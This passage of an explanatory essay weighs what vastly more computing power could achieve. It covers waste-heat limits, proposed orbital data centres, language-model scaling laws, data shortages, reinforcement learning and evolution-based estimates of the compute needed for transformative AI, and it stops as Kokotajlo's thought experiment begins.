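Boiling is an odd choice of limit, though, because the damage would start far sooner. New heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would be 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has an effect of nearly 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect about 3 °C of warming from it. By that comparison, 1 per cent would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 °C, on top of greenhouse warming. The formula above gives only 0.7 °C because it ignores feedbacks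 such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. If all energy use grew at 15 per cent a year, it would reach the 1 per cent mark in 27 years.

All of this concerns heat from fuel. As Zhu and Zhu point out, solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that was going to warm the Earth anyway, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. A nuclear plant releases about three joules of heat for each joule of electricity. But solar panels can also add heat, because they are dark. A pale desert might reflect 35 per cent of the light falling on it and a panel 5 per cent. The panel then absorbs an extra 30 per cent of the light and turns perhaps 20 per cent of the total into electricity, so each joule of electricity comes with one and a half joules of new heat. Panels over dark ground or water add little or no new heat.

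The bigger problem for solar power is the area it needs. Ordinary panels would have to cover about 30 million square kilometres, the size of Africa, to average 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts.

Electricity, chips and money become obstacles to computing growth on Earth within about five to ten doublings, before waste heat, which sets a limit after about 14 doublings. A computer using the Jupiter figure could not be on Earth, because it would give off more than six times as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. Even the layer of air that radiates to space would have to reach about 150 °C.

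### Data centres in orbit

A few companies want to put data centres in space much sooner than that, mainly to get round the shortage of power on Earth. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which would orbit between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up and exchange data by laser. It also asked to be exempted from the usual deadlines for getting satellites into orbit. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX calls the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by their energy use, and one of the second type uses the whole output of its star. The FCC's acceptance of the application only opened it to public comment.

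In its prospectus, SpaceX describes adding 100 GW of orbital computing a year. At 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, this would mean launching about a million tonnes a year. Starship, the rocket it is developing for the purpose, should carry 100 tonnes, so it would have to fly about 10,000 times a year, or more than once an hour. By March 2026, SpaceX had put a total of roughly 7,400 tonnes into orbit. Under the plan, it would launch that much every three days. Musk has also talked of launching a terawatt of computing a year from Earth, according to Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers*.

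The first design, AI1, is less ambitious. SpaceX's web page *Starmind* describes a satellite 70 metres across that supplies its chips with an average of 120 kilowatts, at 70 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, satellites supplying 100 GW would weigh 1.4 million tonnes. The page projects that a factory will produce thousands of satellites from as early as late 2027, but the prospectus expects the first launches in 2028 at the earliest. A million AI1 satellites would supply 120 GW, as Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) notes, or about twice what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

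The computers flown in space so far are tiny. Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to run one of Google's AI models. It planned a second for October 2026 with a hundred times the power of the first, though still only about 8 kilowatts. Google's own project, Suncatcher, is a cluster of 81 satellites that it intends to build with the satellite-imaging company Planet. The two companies plan to launch two prototypes in early 2027 (Michigan Public, 2026).

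Orbit is attractive because a solar panel in a suitable orbit sits in the sun almost all the time, with no clouds or air in the way. SpaceX claims more than five times as much energy per square metre as on the ground, and *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026) quotes Google as claiming up to eight times as much.

### Cooling a gigawatt in a vacuum

Critics often point out that a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it can only radiate it. At 330 K (57 °C), a reasonable temperature for a chip's coolant, a perfectly radiating surface gives off 672 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so a gigawatt needs about 0.75 square kilometres of panel. Sunlight and heat from the Earth would increase this area somewhat.

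The solar panels would be several times bigger than the radiator. AI1's array should produce 250 watts per square metre, according to BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*, so a gigawatt would take 4 square kilometres of panels.

Weight is the more serious problem. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for one gigawatt would weigh 77,000 tonnes, while SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne allows only 10,000 tonnes for the whole system. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that light carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. They would weigh between 2,800 and 5,900 tonnes per gigawatt, or 28% to 59% of the allowance. Engineers have built prototype panels from suitable material, but nobody has flown radiators that light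 at anything near the necessary scale.

Like any swarm, the satellites are easier to cool than a solid planet but harder to use as one machine. The Next Web doubts that developers could train a model across many satellites. SpaceX mostly writes about running trained models, which is easier.

### Whether it would pay

Sam Altman of OpenAI has called orbital data centres "ridiculous" in present conditions, and analysts at the research firm Gartner wrote of "peak insanity" and expected no practical use for decades, if ever, according to IBM. Altman had considered buying a rocket company for the same purpose the previous summer. Musk, who called the idea a "no-brainer" in January 2026, says computing in orbit may be cheaper than on the ground within two or three years. But SpaceX told investors that its orbital plans rely on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according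 to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to disclose such risks, and the wording protects them from lawsuits, so the warning isn't strong evidence that SpaceX privately expects to fail.

The case for putting processors in orbit depends heavily on the launch price. Space Insider estimates that launching one AI processor, with its share of the satellite, costs about $74,000 on SpaceX's present Falcon 9 rocket and would cost about $1,600 if Starship meets its long-term target. On the ground, a 1,000-watt chip running for five years uses about 44,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs roughly $3,000 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launching it on Falcon 9 would therefore cost far more than it saved. At the Starship target, about $1,400 would be left to pay for solar panels, radiators and the rest of the satellite,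 so even then free sunlight alone would be a weak reason to go to orbit.

The better argument is speed, since a satellite doesn't need a grid connection, which takes five to eight years to get. A company that can start using its chips years earlier might accept a higher price. But this helps only while power is the bottleneck. The Forethought analysis suggests that by the time Starship flies often enough, in perhaps three to five years, chips may be scarcer than launches, and moving computing to orbit would not relieve that shortage.

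Repairs are another problem. Radiation damages electronics and causes errors, so the satellites need shielding or software that corrects mistakes. SpaceX plans to test its hardware rigorously on the ground so that weak parts fail there, and to shift work away from satellites that break down. The chips would still age, and operators would have to replace them every five or six years, according to Scientific American. If SpaceX launched 100 GW a year and each satellite lasted that long, the fleet would stop growing at 500 to 600 GW, because every launch would then replace old satellites. To grow past that, SpaceX would have to keep increasing the launch rate.

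### The distance to Kardashev II

SpaceX's "first step" of a million AI1 satellites would use 120 GW. The Sun puts out 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much, so using its full output would take more than 51 further doublings. If capacity instead grew by a steady 100 GW a year and the satellites never wore out, it would take over 200,000 times the age of the universe.

The Jupiter figure is closer. Panels like AI1's would need 25 times the area of the Earth's disc to collect 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, so most of them would have to orbit the Sun rather than the Earth. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the whole system would weigh only 8 trillion tonnes, about as much as a rocky asteroid 18 kilometres across. Building it would take no material from Jupiter and at most a tiny fraction of Mercury.

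Rockets carrying a million tonnes a year from Earth would take 8 million years to lift the computer's hardware. SpaceX hopes eventually to manufacture on the Moon and launch cargo into space electromagnetically, which it believes could add terawatts of computing each year. At one terawatt a year, the job would still take 800,000 years. To finish within a human lifetime, factories in space would have to keep doubling their output by building more factories, as Armstrong and Sandberg imagined on Mercury.

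## What does more computing power buy today's AI systems?

A language model trained with more compute predicts text better, and developers can estimate in advance how much better. By the same calculations, halving a model's error takes between 49 and a million times as much compute, depending on how researchers define and measure the error.

### Scaling laws

Developers use a model's *loss* to measure how well it predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 per cent. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero.

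Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages. Over eight orders of magnitude of compute, C, the loss followed the formula

L = (C₀/C)^α, with α = 0.050,

where C₀ is a constant. This is a *power law*. Multiplying the compute by k multiplies the loss by k^(−α), so halving the loss takes a factor of k = 2^(1/α). With α at 0.050, that is 2²⁰, or about a million. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent.

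Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero. Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so later formulas split the loss into an irreducible part, which no model can remove, and a reducible part, which shrinks with scale.

Their results also suggested using most extra compute for bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla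 beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Later researchers attributed the earlier result partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team used and to the parameters the team left out of the count.

One of Hoffmann's formulas was itself wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, is

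L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The first term is the irreducible loss. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If developers divide the training compute, about 6ND FLOP, between N and D in the best way, the reducible loss falls as C^(−α), where

α = (0.348 × 0.366)/(0.348 + 0.366) = 0.178.

With an exponent of 0.178, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute (2^(1/0.178)). Other teams get different exponents, depending on their text, how they split it into tokens and how much loss they treat as irreducible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for small models of modern design.

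| Measurement | Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the loss | Loss remaining after 10¹⁰ times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, total loss | 0.050 | 1 million times | 32% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, reducible loss | 0.093 | 1,700 times | 12% |
| Hoffmann's original fit, reducible loss | 0.154 | 90 times | 3% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, reducible loss | 0.178 | 49 times | 1.6% |

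Nobody fully understands why the loss follows a power law. One popular explanation is that patterns in language also follow one, with a few very common patterns and many rare ones. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws even for data whose correlations have no power-law structure. When the researchers trained models on simpler and simpler versions of language, the scaling exponents changed steadily. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, includes the question of when scaling laws break down.

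### Ten more orders of magnitude

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for a later model, Anthropic's Mythos, based on 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

A computer running at 10³⁰ FLOP/s, about what today's chips could do with power equal to Jupiter's heat output, would perform 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP in 58 days. That is about 10 billion times as many as Grok 4's training run used.

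According to the corrected formula, a well-balanced run of Grok 4's size would reach a loss of 1.864, of which only 0.047 is reducible. Ten billion times as much computing power would shrink the reducible part about 60-fold, to 0.0008, and bring the total loss to 1.818. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 15.5 to 16.2 per cent.

The calculation applies the formula far outside the range of its data. Hoffmann's largest model, trained on his largest dataset, would have used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so even Grok 4 lies four orders of magnitude outside the measured range. The irreducible loss also has a standard error of 0.03, more than half of the 0.047 estimated to remain, so the remaining gain could be almost zero or considerably larger than the formula implies.

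A small change in average loss can also reflect a large change in ability. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is a thousand tokens long and depends on one difficult token. If the model's probability of getting that token right rises from 1 to 90 per cent, its average loss on the solution falls by only 0.0045.

### The supply of text

More compute helps this much only if the data grows with it. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which the corrected formula supports, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens. The data needed grows as the square root of compute, so a run with 10 billion times as much compute needs 100,000 times as many tokens, or about 4 × 10¹⁸.

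Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. The planet-sized run would need nearly 14,000 times that. If everyone alive speaks 16,000 words a day, humanity would take about 70 years to say that much. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but even the upper end is 4,000 times too small.

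Text would run short long before anybody built a planet-sized computer. A balanced training run would use up the stock of 300 trillion tokens at about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 54 times Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, training would reach that scale in about two and a half years, which fits Villalobos and colleagues' forecast that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The compute needed is also, by coincidence, close to the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect chips to start waiting for data from one another.

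Developers could keep enlarging the model after the text ran out, but nearly all of the planet's extra computing power would be wasted because the third term of the formula would stop shrinking. With 300 trillion tokens, that term is 0.011, so even an infinitely large model could cut today's reducible loss by less than a factor of 5, compared with a factor of about 60 if text were unlimited.

One way around the shortage is *synthetic data*, which is text written by AI models. It works well for passing on abilities that a model already has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. Going beyond the original model is harder, because its writing contains its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Developers need a way to tell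 good output from bad, such as running a program the model has written to see whether it works.

Many kinds of work have no such test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it.

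### Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

Some abilities seem not to improve smoothly with more computing power, even when the loss falls smoothly. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved steeply. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, no model did better than guessing until Google's PaLM, which took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

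Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If an answer earns a mark only when every token is right, a steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like a sudden jump in the score. For a ten-token answer, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time produces a perfect answer 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token, the figure is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent.

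They tested this in three ways. First, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many changes would turn its answer into the correct one, and the sudden jumps became smooth curves. Second, they examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Third, they scored ordinary image-recognition networks by equally strict rules, which made the networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

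Strict scoring explains many of the jumps, but it is sometimes appropriate. A program with one wrong character may not run, so a gradual improvement in an AI system's coding can suddenly benefit its users.

Some jumps also remain when researchers change the scoring method. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes at equal loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On several knowledge and mathematics tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and this threshold remained under scores that give partial credit. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting numbers. At some sizes, certain copies mastered a task while others failed completely. The chance of success rose smoothly with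 size, but a developer who trained only one model at each size would have seen a jump.

Developers can sometimes predict an ability before it appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. By measuring this shift, they could sometimes predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability without the extra training. Four times the compute is two doublings, and the planet-sized run is 33 doublings beyond Grok 4.

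### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute into *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful methods more likely. This doesn't require human text, though somebody has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. According to SemiAnalysis's *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from RL and other later training. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check this.

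Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring the returns. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

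R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91 per cent of the gain and a hundred times brings 99 per cent. For a fixed model and set of problems, extra compute therefore soon adds almost nothing to the score.

The training recipe determines the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. A larger model also did better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that it matched the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute.

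Most training runs stop before they reach the flat part of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits the earlier part just as well. Both rules predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute used to fit them, but predicted coding and planning scores less well. The simpler rule can't hold for ever, since no score can exceed 100 per cent.

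### Longer reasoning and its cost

RL also taught models to use compute after training. A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and usually does better when it can use more steps. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from this longer reasoning, and that RL training itself uses compute very inefficiently.

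Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. They plot scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33 to 66 per cent. Since the second line is half as steep, Ord concludes that RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning compute. A later OpenAI graph fits this conclusion, as the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent when RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

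The length of the model's attempts could explain why the slope is exactly half. If attempts grow longer in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps.

Ord also compares RL with pre-training, the initial training on text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching one such step with longer reasoning would take a 1,000-fold increase, so by Ord's rule RL would need a millionfold increase. On these figures, ten orders of magnitude more compute would produce five GPT-sized steps if developers could use it all for pre-training and had enough text, but fewer than two if they used it for RL.

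RL has added little to the total compute used for training so far because it started from almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used less than 4 per cent as much compute for RL as for pre-training. If RL accounts for 1 per cent of the total, multiplying it by ten adds only 9 per cent to that total. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts, as xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4, a tenfold increase in RL means the whole training run needs 5.5 times as much compute. Ord estimates that RL had already grown a millionfold by November 2025, while no more than doubling the compute used for training. Another millionfold increase would not be feasible on Earth.

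That would leave developers with longer reasoning, which they must pay for every time someone uses the model. Ord describes longer reasoning as giving the model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the better use of compute, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original graphs, and Ord had only a few points to measure the slopes from. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, results improved more than twice as steeply with their recipe as with a common older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's graph would make RL as efficient as longer reasoning, although Khatri's experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's models did.

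Epoch AI also argues that longer reasoning doesn't stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the price. The best scores on FrontierMath have since risen far above 27 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls between fivefold and tenfold a year, but part of that fall comes from small models, which often do better on benchmarks than in practical work.

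Epoch AI's reply makes a stronger case about cost than about intelligence. Epoch AI agrees that RL lets models complete tasks they couldn't do before, however long they reasoned, but also that much of this gain comes from using longer outputs productively. Neither side can say how much RL adds to what a model works out in a single step.

### Compute or better ideas?

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessors didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

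Researchers express such improvements as savings in compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, its gain is tenfold. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold, or nearly threefold a year. Epoch AI's article on AI software collects estimates for pre-training whose error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The article's own guess, which includes later training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Even similar estimates may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum critique, points out that two well-known estimates, of about threefold and fourfold a year, concern the compute needed to train a model, while a third concerns the compute needed to run it.

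Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern model and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Combined, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates for better data and other improvements, the total stayed below 100-fold.

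Their proposed explanation is that the most important gains grow with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage widens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these measurements to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, implies a 352-fold gain from switching to the transformer. The change from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's adds a factor of 3.7, and the other changes bring the total to 3,360. The first two changes, whose gains depend on compute, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

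This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budget to which the study extrapolates. If the gap between the two slopes changes at larger scales, the gain of 352 could be badly wrong.

Better data probably explains some of the remainder. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Many recipe improvements mainly keep very large training runs stable, so they would hardly show up in such a small experiment. Most of the newer collections are also better selections from the same web pages, and selection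 can't improve a finite stock indefinitely.

If gains from better methods depend on scale, they can't replace compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. When T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until T grows too. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the pattern. Compute has been growing quickly, so researchers may have looked mainly for methods that exploit it, and with a fixed supply of compute they might have found others.

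Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods could perform worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Researchers who can run only small tests would discard these methods. A planet-sized computer would let researchers run full-scale tests that nobody can afford now.

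## What could enormous computing power do without better ideas?

With infinite computing power, a known procedure called AIXI could learn to act well in any world that a computer could simulate. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) proposes it as a mathematical definition of the most intelligent possible agent. Nobody can run it, but it shows that computing power can in principle replace insight.

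### A perfect agent and its price

AIXI receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions. It treats every possible computer program as a possible description of the world, and discards those that fail to reproduce what it has observed so far. It then picks the course of action, p, that maximizes

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q).

The sum runs over every remaining program q, where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits and V(p, q) is the total reward p would earn if q described the real world. The first factor gives more weight to simple explanations. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 30-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 40-bit one.

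AIXI is defined so that no agent does better on average across all these possible worlds, weighted in this way. But the list of programs is infinite, and some of them run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs, so no finite machine can complete AIXI's calculation, however fast it is.

Hutter therefore designed a version that a finite machine could run, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each one t steps per decision. It works as follows:

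1. Before it starts, it writes out every possible proof up to some chosen length. It keeps the programs that a proof shows will never overstate the reward they can expect.
2. At each decision, it runs all the surviving programs. Each one proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
3. It takes the action with the highest claim.

If any program within these limits is as intelligent as a human and can prove its claims, AIXItl will do at least as well, even if nobody knows what that program is. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter aimed for a machine slower than the best program by only a constant factor. He achieved this, but the constant is 2^l because the machine has to run about 2^l programs, so each decision takes about 2^l × t steps.

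Even a planet-sized computer would not make a search that large feasible. If Jupiter ran at the quantum bound of 10⁷⁸ operations a second for the age of the universe, it would perform about 4 × 10⁹⁵ operations, or 2³¹⁷. Even if every program finished in a single step, l could be no more than 317 bits, about 40 characters of text. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits. If specifying a brain that can learn took only 1 per cent of that, the number of programs to try would have 18 million digits.

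Hutter calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large", and the search for proofs is worse, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that l would be impractically large even for a model of one person's surroundings, and that a later variant by Susumu Katayama, which uses a different kind of programming language, also takes too long.

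### Repeating evolution

Human intelligence evolved through small changes to genomes that already worked. Natural selection preserved the changes that helped, so evolution didn't require testing every possible genome. A planet-sized computer might produce intelligence in the same way without anyone understanding the result.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing that would take. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used it as one of six ways to guess the cost of training "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has two parts:

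- Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- At any moment, nervous systems have together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. This figure comes from about 10²¹ tiny worms, each performing 10,000 FLOP/s.

Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The worms contribute so much to this total because there are so many of them. By Cotra's figures, all 7 billion human brains of 2020 did slightly less computing than the worms, and for most of evolutionary history there were no humans.

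Running on the power that Jupiter radiates, today's chips could reach 10³⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 3,200 years. With the same power, a computer operating at the Landauer limit and erasing a thousand bits per FLOP would take about 40 hours.

The 40-hour figure assumes that the work can be divided freely among processors, but generations have to be simulated in order. Cotra's typical worm has about 7,500 synapses and does 10,000 FLOP/s, so each synapse updates a little more than once a second. A history of 10¹⁶ seconds therefore contains at least 10¹⁶ updates in sequence. At one update per nanosecond, they would take nearly four months with any number of processors. Distance would be less of a problem. Light takes half a second to cross Jupiter, or about 15 years of simulated time at that rate, but animals on separate continents evolve with far less contact than that.

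Engineers could also search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra points out that the number of animals alive depends on how many the environment can feed, which is probably far more than such a search needs. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still die in a flood. She estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough for transformative AI with the methods of 2020. That figure assumes developers already have the data and environments they need.

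### Does the estimate leave out most of the work?

Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the animals' nervous systems, but animals also need something to respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the world around the animals would have to be simulated too. He quotes Alex Guzey's argument that nobody can know which neurons should fire without first computing what the animal would see and feel.

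How much the environment adds depends on how detailed it is. Giving it 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s would raise the total by only 40 per cent. That is almost 10¹² FLOP/s for every 100 square metres of the Earth's surface, comparable to a graphics card that draws a convincing video game, but only 4,000 FLOP/s for each of the 10²¹ worms, less than the worm's own nervous system uses. Using 10¹¹ FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings would raise the total to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

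A simulation might not need such detail. Intelligence might evolve in simple games played an enormous number of times, and builders could start with animals that already had large brains instead of worms. But nobody has identified the simplest world in which general intelligence would evolve, so 10⁴¹ FLOP can't serve as an upper limit.

The other objection is that Earth may have been lucky. Suppose that only one in a million planets with simple nervous systems ever produces a species that can do science. Everyone who asks about evolution would still live on one of the successful planets, whose history led from worms to people. A simulator would have to repeat that history a million times to expect one success, using 10⁴⁷ FLOP in total.

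One reply is that a fair degree of intelligence has evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows both solve puzzles, and our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. This makes it unlikely that every step was a fluke. The last step, from clever animals to a species that builds telescopes, could still have been one, since it has happened only once as far as we know. Luck before the first neurons, such as in the origin of life, doesn't matter, because the simulation could start after that point.

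| Computing speed | Cotra's estimate, 10⁴¹ FLOP | A million attempts, 10⁴⁷ FLOP | Detailed surroundings for every worm, 10⁴⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter's heat output, today's chips (10³⁰ FLOP/s) | 3,200 years | 3 billion years | 32 billion years |
| The same power at the Landauer limit (7 × 10³⁵ FLOP/s) | 40 hours | 4,500 years | 45,000 years |
| Sandberg's solar swarm, today's chips (3 × 10³⁷ FLOP/s) | 1 hour | 110 years | 1,100 years |

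These times ignore the limit on sequential steps. If both objections were right, the increases in required computation would multiply, bringing the total to 10⁵⁴ FLOP, and even the solar swarm would need a billion years. A planet-sized computer could therefore repeat evolution only if its builders can simplify the process, which requires ideas.

### A trillion times more computing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, tried a more generous thought experiment. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagines that in 2016 computers suddenly became 10¹² times faster, with memory and connections to match. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude.) Projects that used 10²³ FLOP in our world would have used 10³⁵, which a machine running at 10³⁰ FLOP/s could do in a little over a day. He proposes five things that researchers could have built by the end of 2020:

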